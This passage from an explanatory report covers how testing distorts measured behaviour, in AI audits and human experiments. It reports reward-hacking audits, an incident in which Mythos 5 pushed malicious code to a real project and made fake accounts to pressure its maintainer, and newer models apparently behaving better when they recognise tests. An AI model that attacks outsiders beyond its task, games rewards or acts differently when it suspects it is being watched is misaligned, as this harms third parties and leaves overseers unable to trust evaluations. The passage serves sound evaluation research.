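| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

Grok 4.5 looked either almost free of reward hacking or strongly prone to it, depending on what the auditor had read. The score also depended on which model did the auditing. With no extra material, Grok 4.5 scored 4.8 when it audited itself and 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol audited it.

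Along with the transcripts, the auditors had received the abstract of the paper describing the benchmark, and the abstract on its own produced most of the increase. The auditors had apparently learned how to set up a tempting task, but little about the particular target's habits. With a differently worded set of reward-hacking scenarios, the transcripts had no effect.

The codebase again lowered the scores in those scenarios for three of the four pairs. Slater and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A realistic project may make the target take the work more seriously, in which case the audits without a codebase exaggerated the problem. That would fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding that agents do worse in evaluations than in real use. Or the codebase may limit the auditor to a setting where it is harder to set up a temptation, in which case the lower scores understate the problem. In the main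 experiment, the codebase clearly improved the realism ratings only for the two pairs whose reward-hacking scores it lowered most. This fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

The extra material had no consistent effect on two other behaviours: going along with harmful requests and giving in to a user who insists on a bad change. The sensitivity may therefore be specific to reward hacking, or to how the researchers set it up. Still, anyone comparing two models needs to use the same auditor, materials and scenarios for both. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors before the main study.

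### When newer models behave better

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network but left the model's internet access on. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the challenge that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

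To find out how common such behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 challenges simulated in Petri. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, both in their reasoning and when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

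Awareness alone could explain such a large drop if Mythos 5.1 is most likely to recognise a test when it would otherwise attack. Suppose it attacks as often as Mythos 5 when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it were equally likely to recognise every run as a test, it would have to recognise more than 99% of them to bring the rate down from 60% to 0.3%. That seems high. Opus 4.8 could pick out ordinary audits in 98% of pairs, but judging one conversation is harder than comparing two. Mythos 5.1 would need to recognise only about 60% of the runs if these were the ones in which it would otherwise have attacked. This is plausible, because a chance to attack an outsider may be what makes a challenge look like a trap.

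The models' stated reasons are some evidence that better training explains the improvement. When the newer models held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. However, a model that suspected its conduct was being tested might give the same reasons as the newer models. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

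The institute had faced the same difficulty when it tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage it, but UK AISI couldn't rule out that they were behaving differently because they recognised the tests.

Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss, even when the model says its surroundings are fake. In July, Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as a simulated character and attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence whether or not the model claims to be in a simulation.

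## Checking whether the results were distorted

Better training and better recognition of tests could each explain why Mythos 5.1 attacked so much less often than Mythos 5. A prober faces the same kind of doubt whenever it finishes a set of probes. A target's behaviour under a probe combines its *disposition*, which is what it would do if nobody were testing it, with its reaction to the probe:

$$\text{observed behaviour} = \text{disposition} + \text{reaction}$$

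A prober that tests under a single condition gets one number, and it can't work out two unknowns from one number. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*, and more data of the same kind wouldn't solve it. A prober that can predict the reaction can subtract it, as the experimenter did with her price list, but most can't predict it.

Suppose a company tests two AI agents to see how often they break a rule.

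| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule when it doesn't suspect a test | 10% | 40% |
| Breaks the rule in obvious tests, which it always recognises | 10% | 10% |
| Breaks the rule in subtler tests, which it recognises half the time | 10% | 25% |

If the company runs only obvious tests, the agents look identical. After 1,000 tests of each, it would know how often each one breaks the rule in those tests to within about 2 percentage points, but it couldn't tell that agent B would break the rule four times as often in real use. Subtler tests reveal the difference because they weaken the agents' reaction to being tested without changing their disposition.

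Comparing two groups of targets cancels out their reaction to being tested only if both groups react equally. People in experiments often try to do what they think the researcher wants. Economists call this an *experimenter demand effect*, and de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimated how large it could be in 11 standard tasks. One of their examples uses the *dictator game*, in which one player splits a sum with another who has no say. Suppose a player would like to give away 4 of his 10 dollars whether or not the recipient knows about the game. He gives 5 when the recipient knows, because he guesses that the experimenter wants generosity, and nothing when the recipient doesn't know, because he guesses that she wants selfishness. The experimenter measures a difference of 5 dollars when the true difference is zero. Assigning players to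 the two versions at random doesn't prevent this, because the version itself prompts the guess.

### Changing what the target notices or expects

The prober can start by running the same probe in more and less noticeable forms. If the target's behaviour changes, it was probably reacting to being tested. If nothing changes, the target may not react to tests, or it may have recognised both forms as tests equally easily. For AI models, realism scores help distinguish these possibilities.

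Making a probe less visible can also change other things about the situation. Four studies gave players of the dictator game different degrees of anonymity, and a fifth, in Sierra Leone, varied whether a white foreigner was present. Giving differed by about 21% on average between the conditions, according to de Quidt and colleagues. But some of that difference may be a normal response to privacy, which people would also show outside the laboratory. The economist George Loewenstein suggested that players in one of the anonymity studies may have been responding to what they thought the experimenter wanted. Elaborate steps to hide who gave what may seem like an invitation to keep the money.

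Next, the prober can change what the target believes is at stake. Munro (2020), in *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents*, did this with an online survey that asked people how much they liked maths and ended with an optional algebra problem. The survey ran in two waves of 316 people each. Munro paid everyone 10 cents for the other questions, and in the second wave a correct answer to the algebra problem also earned a $1 bonus.

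| | Solved the problem without a bonus | Solved the problem with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| People who like maths | 56% | 72% |
| People who don't | 29% | 48% |
| Everyone | 41% | 60% |

The bonus clearly changed behaviour, but which wave to trust depends on what the prober wants to know. To find out who can solve the problem, it should offer the bonus, since some people who could solve it won't bother otherwise. To find out who likes maths, it may do better without the bonus. If 46% of people like maths (the average for the two waves), a correct answer raises the probability that the person who gave it likes maths to 62% without the bonus and 56% with it. A difference of that size could be due to chance.

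### Repeating an early probe

The prober can also repeat one of its first probes near the end. A different result suggests that the earlier probes changed the target or taught it something about the prober. The repeat can't show which of these happened, and practice alone can change performance, as it did for the people stuffing envelopes. An unchanged result is only limited evidence against distortion, because the target may have distorted its behaviour from the start, or may remember its first answer and want to seem consistent.

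The prober should decide in advance which probe to repeat. If it repeats the one with the most striking result, the second result will usually be less extreme because luck contributed to the first. Adaptive testing can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a method of persuasion works half the time. The prober tries it, drops it if it fails, and tries it once more if it works. Its recorded success rate will be 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time. The average is 37.5%, although the true rate is 50% and no target reacted to being tested.

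Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green warn in *Adaptive Experimental Design* that averages from adaptive experiments are prone to this kind of bias. Their experiments choose each person's treatment at random, with probabilities that shift towards the treatments doing best. They reduce the bias by giving more weight to results from treatments that were unlikely to be chosen. The corrected estimates can be very imprecise for rarely chosen treatments.

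### Behaviour nobody prompted

Another check is to compare how the target responds to a probe with how it behaves when a similar situation arises naturally. For example, in the 1920s studies that gave the *Hawthorne effect* its name, researchers changed the lighting at the Hawthorne plant, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. According to the usual story, output rose after every change, even when the room became dimmer, because the workers were responding to the attention.

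Nobody had formally analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and scholars thought they had been destroyed. Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, recovered the data and found that the famous pattern was "entirely fictional", though they did find hints of a subtler effect. Organizations and Markets' *The Hawthorne Effect Revisited* (2009) quotes their two main pieces of evidence. Output tended to be higher during experiments than at other times, and it responded more to the experimenters' changes in light than to natural ones.

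The second finding is more useful here because it compares prompted and unprompted responses to changes in light. If the workers had cared only about how well they could see, the source of a change shouldn't have mattered. But daylight changes gradually and varies with the weather and the season, which may affect output in other ways. Levitt and List call the evidence weak. A prober that uses old records or chance events for comparison has the same difficulty, because it didn't choose when the events happened. It should look for events that resemble the probe as closely as possible, including in how suddenly they occur.

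### Leaving some targets alone

The prober must plan the last check before it starts probing. It picks some targets at random, never probes them, and later compares them with the others using information it would have collected anyway, such as sales or complaints. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the difference shows that probing changed the targets' later behaviour. The comparison can't show how the unprobed targets would have responded to a probe, or which probe caused the change. It also underestimates the effect if the targets talk to one another.

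The group left alone has to be large enough to reveal a difference. With 1,000 targets, half of which would renew a contract, leaving 100 alone gives a standard error of about 5.3 percentage points for the difference in renewal rates. Leaving 500 alone reduces it to about 3.2 points.

Adaptive experiments tend to keep too few targets for comparison, because they assign more people to whichever treatment is doing best. Offer-Westort and colleagues therefore keep the control group about as large as the group receiving the leading treatment. For instance, if the control group is three people smaller and the next batch has ten people, they first reserve 30% of the batch for the control group. But their controls still answer the survey, so this design measures the effect of a treatment on people who know that researchers are studying them. To measure the effect of being studied, the prober also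 needs a group that it doesn't question at all.

### When people respond to the rule

People may also change their behaviour because of what the prober does with its results. The online retailer Alibaba once offered discounts to customers who had left a product in their basket for 24 hours, and customers began leaving products there that they might otherwise have bought immediately. Munro uses a similar example to show why an ordinary randomised trial can lead to the wrong rule.

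A shop makes 10 dollars on each sale, or 5 if the customer has a coupon. Half its customers are always-buyers, who buy with or without a coupon. The rest are reluctant buyers, who never buy without a coupon and buy 75% of the time with one. Giving a coupon to a reluctant buyer earns the shop 3.75 dollars on average, while giving one to an always-buyer loses it 5 dollars. The shop can't see which type a customer is, but it can see whether they leave the product in their basket, as reluctant buyers do, or pay at once, as always-buyers normally do.

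In an ordinary trial, the shop hands out coupons at random, regardless of what customers do with their baskets. Always-buyers have no reason to wait, so coupons in the trial are profitable for customers who leave the product and unprofitable for everyone else. The shop then decides to give a coupon to every customer who leaves it, and expects to make $6.875 per customer.

Under this rule, however, an always-buyer can save 5 dollars by waiting. Munro assumes that the inconvenience of waiting is as bad as losing between 0 and 10 dollars, with every amount equally likely, so half the always-buyers wait. The shop then makes only 5.625 dollars per customer.

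| Chance of a coupon after leaving the product | Always-buyers who wait | Profit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.000 dollars |
| 50% | 25% | 5.625 dollars |
| 75% | 37.5% | 5.703 dollars |
| 100% | 50% | 5.625 dollars |

The best rule gives a coupon to 75% of the customers who leave the product. Fewer customers who would buy without a coupon then think it's worth waiting for one, so leaving the product is better evidence that a customer needs the coupon.

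A second ordinary trial wouldn't reveal this rule, even if the shop ran it after always-buyers had started waiting. Among the customers who now leave the product, a coupon still raises profit by an average of 0.83 dollars, so the shop would again conclude that it should give one to all of them. The trial measures a coupon's effect on customers who are already waiting, but not how many always-buyers would stop waiting if coupons became less certain.

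Munro's solution is to experiment with the rule itself. In each period, the shop announces the chance of a coupon for each kind of behaviour, gives customers time to adjust, and records the average profit. It then fits a smooth curve to the results so far, with wider margins of error for rules unlike any it has tried. Next, it tries the rule with the highest profit at the top of its margin of error. This method, a form of *Bayesian optimisation*, needs no model of why customers behave as they do. In a simulation based on the maths survey, with 2,000 people in each period, it quickly found a rule close to the best one.

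The method assumes that small changes in the rule cause only small changes in overall behaviour. It also assumes that customers don't try to influence future rules, so it doesn't cover the patient buyers who refuse a good price to get a lower one later. Because the shop tries one rule at a time, it may mistake a seasonal rise in sales for the effect of a new rule.

*Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic* (Munro, 2022) describes a variant that gives different people slightly different rules at the same time, then moves the rule in the direction that worked better. In simulated sales to customers who could misreport their characteristics, this method earned 0.25 less revenue on average than the best pricing rule. A seller that kept re-estimating its rule from the latest customer data, without testing how people would respond to a change, earned 24.45 less. However, people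 can respond to these small variations only if they know which rule applies to them.

Some reactions help the prober. In another of Munro's examples, a firm offers an upgrade to customers who have completed a training course. The offer persuades only advanced customers to take the course, and those are the customers the firm wants to reach. The firm should therefore offer the upgrade to everyone who completes the course.

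### Asking for distortion on purpose

Many probers can't keep changing a rule until they find the best one, but they may still be able to find out how much the target would change its behaviour to please them. De Quidt and colleagues did this by hinting to one group of participants that they hoped for a result in one direction, and to another group that they hoped for the opposite. If these hints are stronger than any in the ordinary instructions, the undistorted average should lie between the two groups' averages.

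In the weak version, the researchers said they expected participants to do more, or less, of something than they normally would. In the strong version, they said "You will do us a favor if you" do more, or less, than normal. Across seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, the gap between those asked for more and those asked for less averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the weak version and 0.6 with the strong one. De Quidt and colleagues conclude that demand effects in typical experiments are probably modest.

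The method would fail if many people did the opposite of what the researchers asked. To check, de Quidt and colleagues had about 1,000 people make the same choice twice, adding a strong request the second time. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and 5% moved the other way.

Paying people didn't reliably make them ignore the requests. In the games where the researchers compared real and imaginary money, participants followed the requests about equally closely with either. But in a task of repeatedly pressing two keys, the strong requests changed unpaid participants' behavior about 3.5 times as much as that of participants who earned 1 cent per 100 points.

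The same method can put limits on the effect of a treatment. Without any requests, paying participants raised their scores in the key-pressing task by 541 points. To estimate the lowest plausible effect, de Quidt and colleagues compared paid participants asked to work less hard with unpaid participants asked to work harder. The paid group still scored 177 points more. Reversing the requests gave an upper limit of 949 points. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain all of it.

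In the dictator game, participants divided 1 dollar. With the weak requests, they gave an average of 31.8 cents when the researchers expected less and 38.2 cents when the researchers expected more. With the strong requests, the averages were 25.1 and 43.4 cents. Each average has a standard error of about 1.5 cents. Widening each range by two standard errors at both ends gives about 29 to 41 cents for the weak requests and 22 to 46 cents for the strong ones.

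The wider range is safer when the original design may have sent a strong message. The weak requests changed giving by 17%, less than the average difference of 21% in the five earlier studies that varied anonymity or the presence of a foreigner. The strong requests changed it by 42%.

Neither range covers distortion that serves the target's own interests. A job applicant may exaggerate much more to get the job than to do a researcher a favour. De Quidt and colleagues also note that requests stop working if participants suspect the researchers of hiding their real aim.

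### Turning a reaction into a range

For a target with its own reasons to distort, the prober can use the difference between obvious and subtle probes instead. Suppose the company from the start of this section finds that agent B breaks the rule in 10% of obvious tests and 25% of subtler ones. If the agent recognises all the obvious tests and a share *s* of the subtler ones, then

$$\text{true rate} = 10\% + \frac{25\% - 10\%}{1 - s}$$

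The 15-point difference comes only from the tests that the agent failed to recognise, so dividing it by the share of such tests gives the full size of the agent's reaction.

| Share of subtler tests recognised | True rate of breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 70% |

The company doesn't know *s*, but it may be able to narrow it down by asking the agent afterwards what it thought each task was for. If the company puts *s* between 25% and 50%, the true rate is between 30% and 40%. With 400 tests of each kind, the standard error is about 3 percentage points at the lower end and 4.6 at the upper end. Allowing two standard errors each way widens the range to 24% to 49%.

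This calculation assumes that the subtler tests differ from the obvious ones only in how often the agent recognises them, and that the agent is no better at recognising tests when it would otherwise break the rule. If it is better, as Mythos 5.1 may have been, the relevant share is higher and so is the true rate. Even so, the range may be enough for a decision. If the company will only use an agent that breaks the rule less than 20% of the time, it should reject agent B, even though agent B would have passed on the obvious tests alone.
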